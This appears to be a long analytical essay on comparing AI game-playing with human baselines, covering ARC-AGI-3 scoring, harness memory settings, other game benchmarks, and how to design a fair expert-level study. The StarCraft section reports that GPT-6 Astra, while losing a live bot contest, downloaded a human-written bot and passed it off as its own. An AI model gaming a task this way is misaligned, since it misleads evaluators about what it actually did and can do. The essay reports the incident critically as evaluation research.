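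Because a level can score up to 115%, high scores on some levels can make up for a low one on another. An agent that scores the maximum on the first five levels could use 26% more actions than the baseline on the sixth and still score 100% for the game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says a perfect score means that the AI at least matched the median human on every level, which isn't quite right.

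Official runs also stop an agent once it has taken five times the baseline number of actions on a level. ARC Prize expects this to make a negligible difference, because a level completed that slowly would score at most 4%. However, the agent loses its chance at later levels, where it might do better. When Han and colleagues raised the action and time limits together, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 47.3% to 51.7%.

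### Second-best player or median finisher

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the baseline was the second-best of the ten first-time players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that ARC Prize left out the best player to avoid relying on an outlier. ARC Prize switched to the median person on each level on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). Only people who completed the level count, and if their number is even, the baseline is the slower of the middle two.

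Suppose that five of ten people complete a level, in 20, 24, 30, 45 and 60 actions, and an agent takes 40. Its score depends heavily on the choice of baseline:

| Baseline | Actions | Agent's level score |
|---|---|---|
| Best player | 20 | 25% |
| Second-best player (old rule) | 24 | 36% |
| Median finisher (current rule) | 30 | 56% |
| Average of the finishers | 35.8 | 80% |

ARC Prize gave two reasons for the changes it made in April. First, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match the second-best player, so ARC Prize adopted a median baseline. Second, a player who easily beat the baseline on almost every level could still score below 100% overall because of one weaker level, so ARC Prize raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%.

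The real baselines changed less than the one in the example. *Workspace Optimization* compares the 15 games that ARC Prize republished on the same day and finds that their combined baseline rose from 9,215 to 10,253 actions, or 11.3%. Because of the square, this rise would increase a level score below the cap by about 24%. ARC Prize put the overall effect at half a percentage point for both people and AI. That is plausible for the AI systems of the time, whose scores were close to zero, but seems low for people.

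The switch makes no difference on levels that only two or three people complete, because the median finisher under this rule is then also the second-best player. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished, so the two rules give the same baseline on the last and most heavily weighted level.

The median can also jump when so few people finish. If the fastest person in the example had given up, the remaining four would have taken 24, 30, 45 and 60 actions. The baseline would then be 45, and the agent would score 115% for its 40 actions instead of 56%.

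### What the average tester scored

When ARC Prize introduced the benchmark, it reported that humans could solve 100% of the games and that the best AI systems scored below 1%. In *momom2's shortform*, the commenter momom2 called this "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its methods to get the result it wanted. The two percentages do measure different things. As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% means only that at least two people finished each game that ARC Prize kept, while the AI figure is an RHAE score. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) also note that the human baseline is 100 "by construction".

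Scoring the people in the example against their own median shows the difference. The five who finished the level get 115%, 115%, 100%, 44% and 25%, an average of 80%. The other five didn't finish and get zero, so the average for all ten is 40%.

The released data also support this. ARC Prize published 342 replays of people playing the 25 public games, and only 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten players finished r11l, the easiest game, while two of the 14 who played bp35 finished it.

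ARC Prize also lists how many levels the ten best attempts at each game completed. A game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so these numbers limit how high each person's score could be. Averaged over the 25 games and all testers, the maximum is about 59% if the players outside the top ten completed nothing, and 64% if they did as well as the listing allows. The actual average was probably much less than 64%, because many of those who completed a level used more actions than the median.

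OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. momom2 had guessed 40% to 80% from the published graphs. The average on the private games is probably lower, since ARC Prize made them harder for people as well as for AI.

The baseline also becomes more selective as a game goes on. In su15, a game with nine levels, only three of the 13 players got past level 4. Levels 5 to 9 carry 78% of the weight, so for most of the score, an agent is compared with the median of the three best players.

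ARC Prize had a good reason to select the games this way. It wanted to test whether AI can do what untrained people can do, and a game that nobody finishes is useless for that. It also published the selection rule and the replays, so "p-hacking" seems too harsh. Its claim that typically five or more people beat each game holds for 16 of the 25 public ones. But these results support the claim that people *can* solve the games, which is much weaker than the claim that a typical person scores 100%.

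At launch the distinction hardly affected the comparison, because 48% was still about a hundred times the best AI score of 0.5%. It mattered a lot a few months later, when Claude Opus 5.0 scored 40.7% on the public games in the official harness. That score is well under half the nominal human level, but only about seven points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

### From under 1% to 100%

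In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score at 0.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.4%, GPT-5.4 at 0.2% and Grok-4.20 at 0.1%. If every game had six levels, an agent could score 0.5% by matching the baseline on the first level of one game in ten and failing everything else. Although the squared formula can give a competent but slow player a low score, scores this low also mean that the models completed very few levels.

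Progress was slow at first and then very fast. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, and ARC Prize found that it had used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November, but only with a special test setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). It scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026).

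Systems built for the benchmark improved too. In August 2025, Tufa Labs won a preview competition with 12.58% on three hidden games. Its program learned which actions were likely to change the picture, then explored mainly by trying those. The company also won the 2026 competition, which used a different set of private games, with 72.56%. The winning system can run offline, and its score was close to GPT-6.2 Astra's in the standard harness.

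### How much the model may remember

The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores comes mainly from what each harness lets the model remember. ARC Prize originally ran every model with the same short prompt and no added tools, to measure the model rather than the skill of whoever wrote the harness. To show how easily someone could inflate a score, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

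ARC Prize's early tests also suggested that specialised harnesses don't transfer well between games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but the model still scored 0% on bp35 with the harness. ARC Prize therefore put such systems on a separate community leaderboard.

OpenAI objected to the official harness discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action, which forced the model to work out the game again every turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, enough for about 42 grids at one character per cell. The human baseline on the public games averages 94 actions per level, so a model playing at a typical finisher's pace would no longer have the start of the level in its history by the end.

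OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its reasoning and uses compaction. A news report by EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score. The two headline numbers also come from different reasoning settings, so it is better to compare the harnesses row by row:

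| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning helps a great deal when the model keeps losing track of its earlier reasoning, but otherwise helps very little. In the Standard harness, the run at maximum effort cost $26,098, compared with $48,090 at medium effort, because the model needed fewer actions.

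Han and colleagues measured several other effects of the harness by adding one feature at a time for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games.

| Change, added to those above it | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with each grid given as text | 13.3% |
| Pictures instead of text | 47.3% |
| Higher action and time limits | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.8% |
| Two files for notes | 70.1% |
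| Every past picture stored for the model to inspect | 94.1% |
| Exact pixel colours on request | 99.0% |

The first step is hard to interpret because the researchers also changed the software they used to access the model. Still, pictures probably helped by saving space, since each takes about 308 tokens, while a text grid takes roughly 4,000. Text worked about as well as pictures in the complete harness, which manages memory better.

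ARC Prize says that people and AI received identical information, but people saw a picture and could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The Provider Adapter score is therefore fairer than the Standard score for comparing AI with people. The adapter's settings are also general ones that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT, so they don't raise the same concern as a harness written for particular games. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models with each other, because each company's adapter may work differently.

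The human testers did not have some of the later features in the table, such as a perfect record of every past screen or a tool for reading exact colours. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 65.8% with pictures and a continuous conversation is probably closer to a result under human conditions than either 13.3% or 99.0%. If OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester is right, the model was already ahead of that tester on these games.

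Raw action counts can still rank systems that have reached 100% on RHAE. With Han and colleagues' harness, Claude Opus 5.0 finished the 25 public games in 7,302 actions, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. In Zeng and colleagues' harness, the model writes a simulation of the game and plans its moves in it. With this harness, Claude Fable 5 finished with 57% of the baseline total. Simulated moves don't count as actions, so a model can practice a level any number of times before playing it.

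These totals make the comparison with people look more exact than it is. Han and colleagues told their model to use as few actions as possible, whereas the official prompt, which ARC Prize says it also gave to people, sets winning as the only goal. The public games had also been online for months when the newer models came out, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been trained on them. The human testers were seeing the games for the first time.

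## What game results show about general capability

During 2026, language models went from completing almost none of ARC-AGI-3's games to finishing them in fewer actions than first-time human players. Treating a result like this as evidence of general intelligence requires three separate inferences.

| Inference | How it can fail | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| From a score to skill at the game | luck, memorised levels, weak opponents or outside help | repeated runs on levels and against opponents that are new to the system |
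| From skill at the game to an underlying ability | the system has some other way to win | success at different games that need the same ability |
| From the ability to performance outside games | real tasks need things that games leave out | scores that predict results on real work |

Suppose a model quickly finds its way out of a maze. If it does just as well in new mazes, it is good at the game. That doesn't show that it can plan, because a player can escape many mazes by following the left-hand wall. And a model that can plan a route through a maze may still organise a delivery round badly, since drivers get stuck in traffic and customers aren't always home.

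Some high scores don't fully show even that a system is skilled at the game. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol play the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games while writing its own simulation of each one. The model completed every level and scored about 99%, but it may have seen these games in training, so Rodionov concludes only that they have become too easy for the best systems. GPT-6 Astra's official scores are better evidence of skill because ARC Prize tested it on unpublished games.

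### The case for using games

AI GameStore (Ying et al.) makes the most ambitious argument for games. It proposes testing AI on a sample of the "Multiverse of Human Games", meaning all the games that people have made or could make for each other to enjoy.

One argument for using games to test general capability starts from the observation that people and many other animals learn through play. People design games as simplified versions of real activities and pass on the ones they like. Any one game requires only a few abilities, but all these games together should require almost all the abilities people need to do well in the world. On this view, a system that learned a representative sample of these games as well as a typical person, with the same amount of play, would have something like human general intelligence.

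This is a much better argument than any based on a single game, because a shortcut that wins at chess won't help with charades. It also gives a reason to use games that people enjoy. Most randomly generated games would be pointless, and we would learn little about ordinary life from skill at them.

The weakest step is the claim that enjoyable games cover what people need to do. Designers leave out the boring parts of life on purpose. A lot of office work is checking figures, waiting for replies and working out what a vague request means, and few games involve months of it.

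The 100 games tested so far cover much less than the argument requires, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge. They started with about 7,500 popular games and kept ones that people can play within a few minutes without specialist knowledge, which ruled out games like poker. Annotators then rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much it required each of seven abilities. The averages were 2.23 for visual processing and 2.04 for timing and coordination, but only 0.95 for planning, 0.50 for social reasoning and 0.20 for memory. The models struggled most with games that required memory, planning or working out hidden rules, but the finding about memory must depend on a small number of games.

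Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives a different reason to use games, although the paper is better known for criticising them. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without the averaging over many tasks, the formula is roughly

efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

where priors are what the system already knew about the task, experience is what it learned from practice, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond both. If two systems with the same priors reach the same level at a new game, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent by this definition. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, so any benchmark can only approximate them. Games are well suited to this because designers can keep inventing new ones, and researchers can count how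 much a player has practised.

*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 reply to this definition written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that our intuitive idea of intelligence comes down to this. The doubt seems reasonable, because learning efficiency is a poor guide to what someone can do today. A surgeon who learned slowly over 20 years is more useful in an emergency than a brilliant first-year student.

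### Buying skill with data or built-in knowledge

Chollet's main criticism is that developers can get a high score at any particular game without making a system more generally capable. They can build in knowledge, as IBM's programmers did for Deep Blue, or supply an enormous amount of practice, such as OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of Dota 2.

Chollet describes a hypothetical program that stores a huge number of game situations along with a good move for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the move. With enough stored situations, this program could master any video game, but it could do nothing else.

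Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used more general abilities to learn it, and could presumably have used them to learn something else. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities that chess requires of people, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Researchers expected that a computer chess champion would need them too. Deep Blue instead won by searching through vast numbers of moves, and its designers learned little about human thought.

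The usual response is that whenever a machine does something that seemed to require intelligence, critics decide that the task didn't require it after all. Chollet replies that the critics are right, because the intelligence was in the engineers who built the machine. His argument is convincing for Deep Blue, which could only play chess, but less convincing for a general model that learns a new game without its developers' help.

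ARC-AGI-3 grew out of Chollet's definition, but its score leaves out an agent's prior knowledge and training, which the definition includes. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% in its better harness is strong evidence that it can efficiently solve unfamiliar puzzle games of this kind, but the score doesn't show how much training on similar games the model needed first.

ARC Prize had raised this problem before Astra existed. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argued that AI systems' reasoning depends on their knowledge in a way human reasoning does not. In their view, AI could reliably automate a task if the training data covered the subject well and the task provided feedback that a computer could check. They warned of "knowledge overfitting", in which a model does well on a test it has never seen because its training covered enough similar material.

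Keeping the games private doesn't show whether Astra does well because of general ability or because it practised on similar games. To find out, researchers would have to learn what Astra practised on, or test it on games unlike any its developers could have prepared it for. If a model's training covers enough kinds of games, the distinction may matter little for games, since most new ones will resemble something it has practised, but it matters more for tasks outside that range.

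### Failures caused by the format

A low score can also be misleading. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied linguists' long-standing distinction between what someone knows and what they do on a particular occasion. A fluent French speaker may fail an oral exam over a bad phone line, and a model that could solve a game's puzzle may fail because it can't read the screen. Firestone suggested giving machines human-like limits, people machine-like limits, or each side a version of the task that suits it.

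*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) took the last approach to an extreme, with 70 games made from short strings of text, usually a single line. Players must discover both the rules and the goal by experimenting. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. For each game, at least one person won on their first attempt, while the best model, Claude Opus 5, beat 50 of the 70. These people were mostly puzzle enthusiasts, and the researchers don't claim that a typical person could win every game.

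Battleday and colleagues rewrote five of ARC-AGI-3's public games as text to find out how much the benchmark's difficulty depends on its visual format. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test in March, completed every level of all five. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, although the medians were almost the same (24 and 23).

The format clearly matters, but this experiment can't show how much. Some of the original puzzles were about shapes and positions, so the text versions couldn't preserve them exactly and may have been easier. Gemini could also carry its reasoning from one turn to the next, which ARC Prize's original harness did not allow. Finally, the text format may have made the games harder for people, who can see at a glance that one shape fits inside another but would find this much harder to work out from a row of letters. A cleaner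 experiment would give the same people and models the same puzzles in both formats.

Battleday and colleagues' other experiment is more useful for identifying an ability. They gave Gemini the rules and goal of each DiG-bench game but no advice about strategy, and the number of games it won rose from 18 to 69. In the one game it still lost, it completed seven of the eight levels, up from two.

Since the format stayed the same, Gemini's earlier losses must have come mainly from difficulty discovering the rules and the goal, rather than from trouble reading the text or carrying out a plan. The researchers ran most games only once, but a difference of 51 games is far too large to be luck. Other benchmarks could separate abilities the same way, by removing the need for one and leaving everything else unchanged.

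DiG-bench also provides a small test of whether an improvement at one set of games carries over to another. Claude Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in ARC Prize's official harness and 95.5% in a harness called Prime Agent. But on the 20 hardest DiG-bench games, it did no better with Prime Agent than with a basic harness. This suggests that Prime Agent mostly solved problems specific to ARC-AGI-3, such as keeping track of a large grid over hundreds of moves. The evidence is limited, however, because Battleday and colleagues chose those games because models did badly on them.

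### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Even a program that has beaten the best human players can lack an ability that its skill seems to require. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, the Go engine that Shin Jinseo later played. The programs trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how its neural network would respond to any position.

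The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the adversary had more points under the computer scoring rules that KataGo used. Critics could dismiss this as a problem with the rules, so the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary.

The second adversary exploited a real weakness in KataGo's play. It got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured them. KataGo responded too late to save the stones. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

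The adversary was terrible at Go. Under the Elo formula, a 97% win rate against KataGo would put the adversary about 600 points above it, and far above every human player. Ratings assume players can be ranked in a single order of strength, which fails here because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs can beat the adversary.

KataGo's developers began training it on examples of the ring attack in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. For one of their own defences, they ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then learned to resist it.

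| Defence | New attack | KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on examples, late 2023 | tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 positions | 91% |
| Training on examples, late 2023 | modified ring attack | 4,096 positions | 65% |
| Training on examples, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | the last adversary in the series | 65,536 positions | 42% |
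| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a separately trained adversary | 512 positions | 81% |

The defences worked well against the attacks they had been designed for, but finding new versions of those attacks took little computing power. The adversary in the bottom row needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the KataGo version it beat. The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, but ring attacks still beat it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never face opponents that would expose its mistakes.

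People can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, and they find its variations about equally easy to handle. KataGo had to learn each variation almost separately. It apparently never learned a general rule for when a ring of stones is in danger, although beginners can learn one. People might have similar weaknesses if an opponent could practise for thousands of hours against a frozen copy of them, but we can't test this.

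KataGo beats professionals who play normally, and these results are good evidence of how it will do against similar opponents. They are much weaker evidence that it understands the concepts a professional would use to win, or that it would cope with an opponent trying to find its mistakes.

### Writing a StarCraft player

A language model can also write a program to play a game instead of playing it directly. In StarSkirmish, a contest created by Kai McPheeters, each model has an hour to write a bot that plays StarCraft: Brood War, the game that preceded StarCraft II. The model can run practice games and revise its code, but it can't intervene once the real games begin.

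*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) reports results from October. Each model wrote five bots, and each bot played 18 games against each of 13 opponents, including ten competitive bots written by people. GPT-6 Astra came first among the models, but it won only 7% of its games against the three strongest bots, or about 19 of 270.

In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had models play the same game by giving orders while it was running. Swerdlow judged that none of them played better than a beginner in 171 matches between models. GPT-6 Astra won all 18 of its games at its highest tested reasoning setting, but it averaged only 12.6 actions a minute, while professionals average hundreds. A Grok 4.6 agent gave six sets of orders in 43 minutes and never built an army. Swerdlow thinks a human beginner could have won every game with a simple early attack.

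Whether writing a bot counts as playing depends on what the result is supposed to show. The bot reacts at machine speed, so its games are weak evidence of how well the model makes decisions under time pressure. By Chollet's reasoning about engineers and their programs, any intelligence on display is in writing the bot. StarSkirmish therefore mainly tests programming and experimentation. The models that practised most against the strongest bots generally scored highest, and the best models began practising against those bots while still losing to them.

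The right human baseline for that test would be programmers given the same hour, starting code and practice opponents. Finished human-written bots are a much harder comparison, because the people who wrote the best ones had far longer than an hour.

The contest also produced a clear example of a score that doesn't reflect skill. Kotzer (2026), in *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament*, reports that GPT-6 Astra was losing to human-written bots in a live version of the contest in early October. It then downloaded Stardust, one of the best human-written bots, and used it in place of its own. McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue. The win rate alone would have suggested that Astra had suddenly become better at writing bots. The models in the October benchmark had no internet access, so they couldn't have downloaded a bot.

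### Predicting performance outside games

If game scores reflect abilities that matter elsewhere, models that do well at games should also do well on other tasks. In September, *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) reported that ten models' scores correlated strongly with their results on four public coding benchmarks. By October, with nine models, the correlation was much weaker.

McPheeters measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite. In October, the correlation between StarSkirmish scores and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used summary of benchmark results, was only 0.26. StarSkirmish scores had also stopped correlating with scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, but they still correlated with scores on a set of olympiad programming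 problems and a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

McPheeters suggests that developers have tuned their models for the most popular benchmarks, so those scores no longer reflect broader ability. That may be true, but nine models are too few to tell. An approximate 95% interval for the correlation of 0.26 runs from −0.5 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strongly positive or even negative. Between September and October, McPheeters also changed the models, harnesses, reasoning settings and scoring method, any of which could have affected the result.

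Game scores can correlate strongly with other test scores even if the tests measure unrelated abilities, because newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. Comparing models of about the same size and age would help with this problem. These correlations also only compare one test with another. To show that game scores predict useful work, researchers would have to compare them with something like the share of a model's code that a company keeps, or the number of customer complaints the model resolves.

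Game results may overstate how well AI performs elsewhere because of the feedback games provide. Chollet and colleagues argued that AI does best when it gets feedback that a computer can check, and games provide this constantly through points, completed levels and wins. A model can try something, check whether it worked and try again. Someone managing a project may wait months to find out whether a decision was right, and may never know what would have happened otherwise.

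A training method can be useful outside games even when the agent it produces is not. In 2019 Chollet pointed out that AlphaZero had not been used beyond board games. Three years later, DeepMind adapted AlphaZero's method to discover faster ways of multiplying matrices, a basic operation in computing. DeepMind had to train a new system to do this, and AlphaZero's skill at chess and Go played no part, so the success was evidence only that the method was general.

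## Setting up a fair comparison, step by step

Comparing a game-playing agent with people involves about a dozen choices, which published reports often don't describe. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about pictures. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested, and only one stated a time limit.

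Kang and colleagues then had people answer 960 of these two-choice questions. When people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, they got 66.9% right, and 13 of 20 AI models beat them. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right, and only six models beat them. Although these questions weren't games, a game's time limit can change human scores in the same way.

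### What the published guidance covers

Canaan and colleagues list seven ways in which a contest can be unfair.

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Input | Do both sides receive the game in the same form, such as pixels on a screen? |
| Output | Do they have the same actions, reaction speed and precision? |
| Experience | Have they spent the same amount of time on this game and similar ones? |
| Knowledge | Can both use what others have compiled, such as opening books? |
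| Compute | Do they have the same computing power? |
| Psychological | Do fear, joy and fatigue affect both? |
| Common sense | Do both know that coins are usually good and dragons usually dangerous? |

Some of these are hard to measure even in principle. Canaan and colleagues consider comparing computing power by energy use, but nobody can tell how much of a person's energy goes into playing the game rather than staying alive.

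In *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, Volz and Naujoks (2020) ask researchers to describe the problem, including the interface and any limit on response time (40 milliseconds in one well-known competition); the program, including its hardware and running time; and the measurement, including the opponents and the number of trials. Their main aim is to make programs comparable with each other.

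*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends giving people and machines the same trials, running a pilot, paying participants fairly and reporting how much people vary. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, developers report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and how the human test differed from the AI's.

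Researchers who give guidance on these comparisons agree that a score means little without the conditions behind it, but their advice on time is much less helpful. Canaan and colleagues ask whether both sides have played for equally long, but a simulator can run an hour of play in three minutes. Volz and Naujoks ask for response times and running times, but not for the game's speed relative to real time. Cowley and colleagues suggest recording how long people take, but give no rule for games that keep moving while a player thinks. A researcher could follow all this advice and still choose whichever measure of time produces the result they want.

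Volz and Naujoks notice part of the problem when they point out that a contest with a fixed time per decision may be a poor guide to how the same programs would do with a different limit. That is a good reason to test an agent under more than one time limit.

### Turning "expert level" into a claim

Suppose a developer has an agent for a real-time strategy game in which players build a base and an army. A game lasts 20 minutes. The simulator can run at 20 times normal speed, and the agent takes 0.4 seconds to choose an action. The developer wants to say that the agent plays at "expert level".

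One claim that a test could contradict is "Playing live at normal speed, on maps it has never seen, the agent scores about as well as the average player in the top 10% of the ranked ladder." This claim covers only the level of play, and an agent could match the experts' scores with a style unlike any person's. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) distinguish "human-level" systems, which match people's scores, from "human-like" ones, which also make similar mistakes.

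The developer also has to define "about as well" with a number. If the game awards 0 to 100 points for completing objectives, the developer might decide that a gap of less than eight points doesn't matter. This margin should be based on the game, for example on the gap between a typical top-10% player and one just outside that group. The developer has to choose it before seeing any results, because with a wide enough margin, almost any agent would count as playing about as well as an expert.

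In this study, people and the agent play separately against the same built-in opponent, because pausing a direct match for the agent would also give the human extra time. The drawback is that beating a built-in opponent is only part of what ladder players do, and the opponent may have a weakness that an agent can exploit repeatedly. The opponent also has to be strong enough that the experts don't all score close to 100.

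### Recruiting, practice and pay

The top 10% of ranked players corresponds to Morris and colleagues' Expert level, if active ranked players count as the skilled population. The average player in the top 10% is near the 95th percentile, so matching that average is harder than reaching the Expert threshold.

The researchers should invite players drawn at random from the ladder. An open call would attract people who have free time or who enjoy playing against AI, and they may be better or worse than other players on the ladder. The researchers should report how many players declined. Members of the research team shouldn't take part because, as Cowley and colleagues note, they have biases about how to do the task.

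Each expert first plays two unscored games on practice maps, using the study's computer and mouse. Without this practice, the first scored games would partly measure how quickly people adapt to the equipment, as probably happened with the unfamiliar paddles in DeepMind's table tennis matches. The agent's developers get the same practice maps and written instructions, which include the scoring rules.

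Players' performance can keep changing after the practice ends. In *Power contours*, Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2019) reanalysed data from a gambling task in which 504 people each made 100 choices between good and bad decks of cards. People favoured the bad decks for about the first 20 choices and the good ones for the last 40, but an average over all 100 choices doesn't show this change. The strategy-game researchers should shuffle the order of the maps and report the experts' average score for each game. If the experts are still improving in the last game, the practice was too short.

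Cowley and colleagues paid online participants about $15 an hour and used a pilot to estimate how long the task would take. Skilled players will probably expect higher pay. A bonus for each win could lead them to give up on difficult maps, as ARC Prize's $5 for each finished game may have done. A bonus based on the average over all games gives them a reason to try on every map. Paying 24 experts $40 an hour for a three-hour session, plus a bonus of up to $60 each, would cost at most $4,320.

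A small pilot can also show whether the instructions make sense and how much scores vary. Cowley and colleagues suggest screening out trials that people may find too difficult or frustrating. This is sensible for many psychology experiments, but here, dropping the maps on which experts do badly would raise the human baseline and make the agent look worse. It would be better to generate the maps by a fixed rule and keep all of them.

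### The interface

Ouyang and colleagues tested some models that used a mouse and keyboard directly and others that gave commands such as "move forward", which a program converted into key presses. They reported the two groups' results separately, which is important because the program does part of the player's work.

To support a claim of expert-level play, the agent should use the mouse and keyboard and see the same screen as the experts, because selecting units and moving the camera are part of the skill. The agent acts once every 0.4 seconds, so it can make at most 150 actions a minute. Many strong players are faster than that, so it doesn't need a separate rate limit.

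The agent's clicks may still need a limit on precision, because the aim is to give both sides similar conditions, not to isolate strategy. The researchers could measure how far the experts' clicks miss their targets in the practice games and add errors of the same size to the agent's clicks.

A program with a human-like delay can still have mechanical advantages. Canaan and colleagues cite the AI researcher Mike Cook, who noticed that OpenAI's Dota 2 agents interrupted spells in ways that seemed impossible for people, even with a roughly human reaction time of 200 milliseconds. Canaan and colleagues add that even a program that plays from pixels can judge far more accurately than a person whether a target is within range. Researchers can't easily remove that advantage, so they should report it.

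### Choosing the clock

At 20 times normal speed, the simulator runs two hours of game time in six minutes, but only if nobody has to stop and think.

If the game doesn't pause while the agent takes 0.4 seconds to decide, 20 × 0.4 = 8 seconds of game time pass, and a small battle may be over by then. To keep the delay to 0.25 seconds of game time, about an average human reaction time, the agent would have to reply in 0.25/20 = 0.0125 seconds, or 12.5 milliseconds, which is 32 times faster than it can.

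People would do terribly at this speed too. A reaction time of 0.25 seconds would take up five seconds of game time. A 20-minute game would last one minute, so someone who makes 200 actions a minute would make only 200 in the whole game instead of 4,000. The experts earned their ladder ranks at normal speed, so we can infer almost nothing from those ranks about how well they would play at 20 times that speed. A human baseline from accelerated games would be so low that a mediocre agent could pass it. The experts should therefore play at normal speed, even if the simulator can run faster.

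The agent can play on several clocks, with quite different results.

| Agent's clock | Game time lost per decision | Decisions in a 20-minute game | Wall-clock time per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused | none | 3,000 | 21 minutes |
| Live at normal speed | 0.4 s | 3,000 | 20 minutes |
| Equal wall-clock time | none | up to 2,850 | 20 minutes |
| 20 times speed, no pauses | 8 s | 150 | 1 minute |

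The paused game stops once every 0.4 seconds of game time, so the agent makes as many decisions as it does in the live game. Any difference between the two scores should then come from the delay. The agent makes 3,000 decisions in 20 minutes of game time. Those decisions take 20 minutes, and running the game between them takes one more. Two hours of paused play therefore take two hours and six minutes, slightly longer than a person needs, although the simulator alone would take six minutes.

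Under the equal wall-clock rule, the agent may pause the game at any time and run it at up to 20 times normal speed, but it has to finish within 20 minutes. At top speed, the game takes one minute to run, which leaves time for 2,850 decisions. The agent can run quickly through quiet periods and spend most of its time on battles.

This is a reasonable test of how much a machine can do in a given time, although no person could play the same way. It also shows when a model is slow. Under this rule, the models Ying and colleagues tested on AI GameStore would have finished only the first seven to ten seconds of each two-minute game.

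The researchers should report the paused, live and equal wall-clock results side by side. The live result at normal speed is the one that tests the claim, and they should say so in advance. Otherwise they could run all three comparisons and emphasize the most favorable result.

Suppose the experts average 68 points, and the agent scores 75 when the game pauses while it decides and 61 in real time. The agent evidently makes good decisions, but too late, and faster hardware might be enough to fix this. If it scored 61 both ways, faster hardware probably wouldn't help. To compare the paused score of 75 with the experts' fairly, the researchers would need the experts to play extra games with a pause key.

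An average can hide some very slow responses, so the study should also report the median latency and the 90th percentile (the time within which the agent finishes 90% of its responses), as Wang and colleagues do for ROAR. It should name the hardware too.

### The learning budget

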